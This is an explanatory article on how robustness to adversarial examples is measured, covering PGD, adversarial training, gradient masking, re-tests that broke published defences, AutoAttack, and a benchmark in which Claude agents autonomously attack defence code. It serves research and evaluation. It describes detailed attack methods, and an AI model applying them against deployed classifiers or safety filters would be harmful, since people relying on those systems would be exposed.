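# Robustness to adversarial examples as a security measure, and how it is benchmarked

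## What robustness to adversarial examples measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The standard case involves an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels it as another animal, although a person still sees a panda. Robustness is the degree to which a model still gives correct answers on such inputs. Researchers usually report it as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within stated limits. They report this alongside clean accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly when the inputs are unaltered.

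Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images with changes too small to see. Usage has since loosened. Goodfellow, who coined the phrase, dropped the requirements that the change be small and that there be an original to change in his 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. His example was a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, staged to confuse a vision model, which tagged it only as "material". He also counted failed attempts as adversarial examples, since otherwise the error rate on them would be 100% by definition. The US standards agency NIST stays closer to the older sense. Its official terminology, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes adversarial examples as test inputs that resemble an original but change the model's prediction. It classes them as evasion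 attacks, which target a model after training, and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

Research on adversarial examples is older than the term. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and co-workers, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could beat a linear spam filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and marks a message as spam if the weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can bring the total under the threshold and keep the message readable by misspelling the few words with the heaviest spam weights and adding some words typical of legitimate mail. Before 2010, researchers were already trying to counter this by spreading the weights more evenly, so that spammers had to change more words.

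Many people also hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version. They suspected that the nonlinearity itself gave protection. Biggio and Roli judge that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for anything else. The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues built an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, open version 2017). It evaded nonlinear classifiers easily, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it against PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust. Their earlier PDF result was the field's first overestimate of robustness, and it came before most people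 had heard of adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the object or its background to change visibly, but it hardly changed at all. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Images made against one model also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without any access to the target.

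### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself. One reason is that without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by replacing the panda with a picture of a bus. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

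An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Someone trying to get into a secure building that uses face recognition needs the system to mistake them for a person who is allowed in. A malware author only cares about getting malicious files classified as harmless.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Most robustness research assumes a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a designer may keep a replaceable key secret but should assume the enemy knows how the mechanism works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

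Capabilities are where most of the simplification happens. The usual rule lets the attacker add a perturbation, written δ, to an ordinary test image x, provided that the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Two ways of measuring size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change across all pixel values. Researchers call a perturbation norm-bounded when its size is limited by either distance.

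*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, adopted the budgets that had become customary. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs and lorries, the l-infinity budget is 8/255 and the l2 budget is 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the l-infinity budget is 4/255. The fractions are in 255ths because computers store each pixel as red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by up to eight levels. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could move a single colour value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image and move each value by little more than two levels.

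According to Goodfellow, budgets are small so that an altered image can keep the original's label, not because attackers need to be stealthy, which he calls a misconception. Scoring a model on an altered image requires the right label, and paying people to label every attack image would be slow and expensive. By this reasoning, the budget should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. He preferred l-infinity for the same reason. Among a set of MNIST digits he compared, the closest two of different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in l2, while random noise that left a 4 perfectly legible measured 4.8. An l2 budget large enough to include that noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. In l-infinity, the noise is smaller than the difference between digits, at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

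### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain how a shift of eight levels out of 255 can overturn a confident classification. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, and answers "cat" when the score is above zero. Its input is a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Each pixel value is between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

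An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, raises each value whose weight is negative and lowers each value whose weight is positive. Each of these moves lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 of them push the same way:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

A picture that scored 0.5, and so counted as a cat, now scores about −0.46. If the attacker had raised or lowered each value at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.017, which is why random noise is a poor test of robustness. In general, the shift from the best attack equals the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of pixels even if the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Under the l2 budget of 0.5, the best attack on the same model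 shifts the score by about 0.28. Robustness results under the two budgets are therefore not comparable.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the network as if it were linear around the image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that most increases the network's error. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images. This is good evidence that treating networks as linear is useful to an attacker, but linearity is less well supported as a full explanation of adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers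 do not always suffer from the problem, and lists several rival explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people do not use. Theorists are still working on the question, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates.

### The score and its bounds

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to input x, and y for the correct label. On a test set of n inputs,

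$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The important word is "every". One successful perturbation is enough for the model to lose the image, however many others fail. And since a perturbation of zero is among those allowed, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

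Nobody can compute this number by trying every allowed change to an image. With a budget of eight levels, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes about 10^3,780 possible images around each original. Cleverer methods help with small networks, but the 2017 paper that introduced the verification program *Reluplex* includes a proof that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Random sampling does not solve the problem, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

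Researchers can bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack searches for an allowed perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed one may have missed a perturbation that works, so the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer on a given image, so the share of images with a correct and certified answer is a lower bound. If a model still classifies 60 of 100 test images correctly under attack, and 35 have correct and certified answers, its true robust accuracy on those images is between 35% and 60%. The lower bound is usually far below the true value unless the designers trained the model with certification in mind, so nearly all published figures for robust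 accuracy are upper bounds from attacks.

A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. An attack that does nothing, for example, gives a robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy. This error always overstates robustness, which favours the person who built the defence. In most other machine learning measurements, a sloppy test is about as likely to understate a model's performance as to overstate it.

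### Projected gradient descent

The attack most researchers use is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training reduces the same loss by adjusting the parameters.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
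2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction. (This is the l-infinity version, which uses only the sign of the gradient.)
4. Project: where a value has left the budget, pull it back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to the second step, for a set number of rounds.

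In symbols, with α for the step size, L for the loss, θ for the model's parameters and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. FGSM is a single large step of this kind. The small steps matter because the network is only roughly linear, so the best direction changes along the way.

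Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and their results show how much the score depends on the attack. They trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations of up to 8 levels, then attacked it in several ways.

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, against a copy with ordinary training, then transferred | 86.0% |
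| PGD, 7 steps, against a separately trained copy with the same defence, then transferred | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Judged by the second row alone, the network would have seemed nearly immune. The last row is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think it would not fall far. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better.

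That confidence was misplaced for many defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual choice of loss. The problem with the loss is easy to reproduce. Multiplying all of a model's internal class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it raises the probability the model gives its top class so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model seems robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, now the standard set of attacks, to remove such faults.

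### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the model as it currently stands, and then updates the parameters so that the model does better on the altered images. The next batch faces the updated model, so the attack keeps up with the defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

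$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep this loss low on average. If the inner problem were solved exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, the model would be safe from every allowed perturbation, including those nobody has invented yet. In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so there is a good argument that adversarial training makes a model robust, but no proof.

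Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples in 2014 and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they also used FGSM to measure the improvement. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained with FGSM learn to handle only that narrow set of perturbations and have no robustness to PGD. Robustness also depends on network size. Small networks trained with PGD returned the same class for every image. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images after PGD training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. PGD training also takes much more computation, because a seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to each training update.

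### Three readings of one number

A robust accuracy of 46% under the norm-bounded threat model is only weak evidence of how well a malware scanner or a filter for indecent images will hold up against people who want it to fail. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited. They say that robustness under it does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, although a model that lacks the first almost certainly lacks the second. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness under it necessary but not sufficient. Calling it necessary assumes that a real attacker can make every change the budget allows, which is true of someone who uploads an image file but less obviously true of someone who puts a sticker on a road sign. Goodfellow described the norm-bounded game as "not a current, applied security problem".

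He argued for studying it anyway on scientific grounds, calling it the drosophila of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is simple and quick to study. The rules are clear, a computer can keep the score, and the defender keeps losing. By this argument, the problem is worth studying whether or not any criminal would shift pixels by eight levels. Carlini and colleagues add that deliberate attacks are a good way to look for rare failures that random testing would miss, and that comparing people and machines on these inputs helps show how differently the two make decisions. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described it as a "toy" problem that remained largely unsolved.

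Croce and colleagues use the score mainly to rank methods, so that researchers can tell which training ideas work. If an attack overestimates every model's accuracy by five points, the ranking doesn't change. But a ranking at one budget may not hold at another, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget to show where the curves of two models cross. A more serious problem is that attacks overestimate some models' accuracy more than others'. Some defences disturb the gradients that the attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking, and a model with such a defence can rank above one that is more robust. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown that most defences proposed up to then rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

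## Nine defences from 2018 that other researchers re-tested

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine papers that reported robustness to a white-box attacker without mathematical proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested all nine defences, each under the threat model from its original paper, and circumvented seven, six completely and one partly. The table gives claimed and re-measured robust accuracy for six of the nine.

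| Defence | Test images | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (for example, rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with an image-generating model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
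| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The budget was about 8/255 in l-infinity, except for cascade adversarial training (about half that) and the input transformations (an l2 budget). Of the three papers missing from the table, one described a network that switches off some of its units at random, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Another described a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors said they did not intend as a defence, and accuracy fell to 5%. Defense-GAN was the one defence that fell only partly, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST.

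### Three ways to lose a gradient

All seven failures came from gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient that PGD follows no longer leads to them. PGD then fails, which makes the defence look robust. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and they found three forms.

Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a one for each tenth that the value exceeds. The values 0.61 and 0.69 produce the same string, because the string changes only when the value crosses a tenth. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

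The remedy is to approximate the troublesome step. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, and only when working backwards to compute the gradient replaces the staircase with a smooth ramp of roughly the same shape. Many defences clean the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. Since g returns nearly the same picture, the attacker can treat it on the way back as if it did nothing:

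$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Using the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes works much less well, and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

Random defences cause a different problem. If the model resizes each image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one random draw says little about the next. The attacker can average over the draws instead. Writing t for a random transformation,

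$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The designers of random resizing and padding dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Their defence has about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but an attacker only needs a sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Averaging ten random draws per step was enough to break the network that switches off units at random.

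Finally, some defences run a neural network in a loop before classifying the image. Computing a gradient through the loop means multiplying one factor for every pass, and the product tends to vanish or explode. (A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000.) An attacker can avoid this by re-parameterising, which means searching over different variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each input with the closest picture that its image generator can produce, and classifies that picture. A perfect version of the defence would leave the generator's own pictures unchanged, so an attacker can simply search among those. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among them, so the defence would give no protection even if it worked perfectly. The real Defense-GAN finds the closest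 picture only roughly, and its errors spoiled this attack. A second attack, which approximated the gradient, succeeded on 45% of images. The 55% that survived are weak evidence for the defence, because they were protected by its imprecision.

The two papers whose claims held up both used adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training was weak, but its paper reported its robustness honestly. Of the nine defences, only the network of Mądry and colleagues had substantial robustness that the re-test could not reduce. Combining adversarial training with one of the other ideas did not help and could reduce robustness. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training, but the re-test found 30%, well below the roughly 50% from adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained the model against an attack that did not work properly on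 the encoding, so the training lacked the adversarial examples the model needed.

### Warning signs

An attacker who knows more, may change more or takes more steps can do everything a weaker attacker can. If the stronger attacker does worse in a test, the attack is flawed. Athalye and colleagues derive several checks from this. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, and white-box attacks should beat black-box attacks. Allowing larger changes to an image should let more attacks succeed, and allowing unlimited changes should let all of them succeed. Random guessing, even with 100,000 tries per image, should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

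Some of the original papers already contained evidence that their attacks were too weak. The designers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, but only 67% against images made to attack a different network, which required no access to the model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, a 2024 re-test of a defence called Sabre, reported that Sabre's designers had measured higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under the single step of FGSM, and that changing one line of code broke the defence.

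Results at large budgets are especially useful for spotting a flawed evaluation. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The paper proposing one defence, built from an ensemble of networks, reported nearly 40% at that budget. It cited its graph of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell as the budget grew, but the accuracy at 0.5 was still far above that limit.

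### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues included these checks in the evaluation guidelines they published in 2019. Their main advice is to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence, because stopping an attacker who does not know about it proves very little. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend finding out why existing attacks fail on a model, and then building an attack that gets round the cause.

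Much of the remaining advice from Carlini and colleagues is a checklist. They recommend that authors double the number of attack steps and confirm that the success rate no longer rises. Authors should also try some attacks that use no gradients, since these can succeed where gradient masking stops PGD, and remove parts of the defence one at a time to see where the robustness comes from. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half, each alone suggests 50% robust accuracy, but the true figure is zero. Carlini and colleagues also urge authors to release their code and trained models. When some members of the group re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

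The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues say a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, do not satisfy them all. They listed mistakes people had already made, and expected later mistakes to be different. AutoAttack became popular as a response to this advice, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

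### Thirteen more defences in 2020

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost nobody tested a new defence with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Researchers from twelve of the thirteen papers replied and confirmed the results.

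Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They did, however, choose them before knowing the results, and they reported every case. Their count of adaptive evaluations is somewhat generous, because their own notes describe at least two of the thirteen papers as having none. Even so, most of the defences' authors had tried to follow the guidelines, and their own attacks failed for several reasons.

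Some evaluations stopped their attacks too early. One paper claimed 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.01, for an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other. That figure came from running PGD for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 steps 10%. Repeating the attack from three random starting points lowered it to 7%. These four changes needed no new idea, only more computing time and some doubt about the original result. Adding a different kind of attack eventually brought accuracy to zero.

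Other attacks optimised the wrong quantity. One defence used ten detectors, one for each class, and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its authors tested it with an attack designed to raise the highest score among the nine wrong classes. But an attack can do this by raising all ten scores together, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. They had initially expected this defence to withstand attack because its authors seemed to have done everything right.

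Researchers also often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how the new defence differed. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image. The ME-Net paper correctly approximated the gradient of the reconstruction, as Athalye and colleagues had done for similar defences, but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 draws reduced accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for a version with adversarial training.

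One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the model's scores jump around and the gradient at any one point is useless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model with this defence from 50.0% to 0.16%. The same type of network keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence removed the robustness it was supposed to improve.

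All of these attacks used known techniques, and most were simpler than the attacks in the original papers. Capable authors missed them partly because a failed attack does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the person running it has usually spent months on the defence. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". Tramèr and colleagues suspect another cause in their own branch of the field, where papers that break defences usually present only the final, successful attack. Readers can copy that attack but do not learn how anyone found it, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote up their failed attempts too.

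Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Testing against a fixed list of attacks therefore can never prove that a new defence is robust. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The pattern continued four years later with *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), a defence inspired by the human eye, which makes small constant movements and sees most of a scene blurred. The model receives each picture as a stack of noisy copies at four resolutions. It also uses predictions from its intermediate layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the intermediate layers often still predict dog. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. For each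 class, it uses one of the highest scores but not the highest, so that a single fooled layer cannot decide the result.

Using AutoAttack, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes. These were among the best published results, and the model had no adversarial training. They also attacked the model with no limit on the size of the change, and the pictures came to look like the target class to a person. This happens with adversarially trained models but usually not with undefended ones, so it seemed unlikely that the gradients were useless.

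Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack used to evaluate the defence was reliable. They retrained the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the attack on it. A sound attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time. They then attacked the released version of the defence, improving the attack step by step.

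| Attack (budget 8/255, 100 test images) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

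The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while building the attack, which shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already averaged over randomness in the 2018 re-tests. The final 11% is far below the 47% that they measured for an adversarially trained network from 2017. The argument from recognisable pictures also failed. Robust models tend to have gradients that form such pictures, but a model can have them without being robust.

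An earlier version of the re-test, by four of the same authors, wrongly reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that their program measured each round of changes from the result of the previous round rather than from the original picture, so the total change could exceed the permitted limit. It reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. An attack that exceeds the limit makes a defence look less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look more robust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, corrected the figures and thanked Fort. They now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) likewise warns researchers not to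 trust ready-made attack software without validating it.

Fort also measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under the correct budget, using a stronger model than the released one, and described the figure as preliminary. This does not contradict the 14% that Zhang and colleagues found, because the models differ, and both figures are far below 48%. Fort also objected to the budget itself. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled the model within 8/255, and most people gave the same wrong answers as the model, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. If a change alters what people see, it is odd to count the model's answer as a mistake. But two pictures and a short list of possible answers are not much evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of their own successful changes did not look like anything.

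*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the whole field as a persistent cycle of proposed defences and adaptive attacks that break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in defences for language models.

### Giving the job to AI agents

According to Zhang and colleagues, by 2024 researchers no longer needed new ideas to break a defence. They mainly had to apply known techniques rigorously until one worked. If so, a machine might be able to do it, and every new defence could face a competent attacker before publication. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark that measures how many published defences an AI agent can break by itself. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and act on the results.

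The researchers searched about 612,000 research papers for defences and narrowed them down to 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. Most of the code would not run, even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose writers had rewritten real defences to be short and easy to analyse.

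The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter them, and must return altered images within that limit. An automatic scorer counts the defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This threshold is easier to reach than the near-zero accuracy in the human re-tests, but some of the 51 defences may be robust enough that even a perfect attacker could not reach it. The agent works in four stages: get the model to run on an image, make it possible to compute gradients, try a single-step attack (FGSM), and extend it into a multi-step attack (PGD).

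| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

All the models named here are made by Anthropic. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the benchmark's first version, of March 2025, and those for the ensemble and Opus 4 come from the July version for the ICML conference. Results on the exercises are a poor guide to results on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

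The March version also shows where the agents got stuck. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. FGSM worked on 13 of those, and PGD on 11. Half of the 40 PGD failures came before the attack started, and had more to do with old and untidy software than with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The agents also struggled with the parts that required expertise in attacks. In one case the agent met a step with no gradient and made one up by summing the pixel values. When a defence masked its gradients and PGD failed, the agent never identified the fix. Giving it the published paper that had already broken the defence did not help much.

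The July 2025 scores are the newest for this benchmark, and they probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) provides more recent evidence from language models. It reports that AI agents doing research autonomously produced white-box attacks on these models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. The agents used no fundamentally new method. Tramèr and colleagues had also used known techniques to break thirteen defences, but in 2020 they thought only people could do this work. *Claudini* proposes attack by such agents as the minimum test for any new defence, and calls claims of robustness that fail it "not credible".

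## AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that anyone can run against an image classifier by choosing only the distance measure and the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein published it in 2020 because they had found that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes tested their defences badly, which they blamed on the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence. With a fixed set of attacks, the defence's author no longer decides how to tune them, and readers can compare results from different papers.

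Two of the four attacks are new versions of PGD that correct problems with its fixed step size and its loss function. Croce and Hein added two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack, which work on different principles and so tend to fail on different models.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size in every round. Too large a step jumps back and forth over good perturbations, and too small a step may not get far from the starting point. The best size varies from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that with a fixed step the loss soon stops rising, usually at a value that a better search can exceed. Running more rounds then helps little, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

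Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

1. Set the step to twice the budget. With a budget of 8 levels the step is 16, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. In each round, work out where ordinary PGD would go next. Take three quarters of that move and add a quarter of the previous round's move, which steadies the search while the steps are large.
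3. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the rounds since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, go back to the altered image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

Writing z for the image that ordinary PGD would produce next, the second step is

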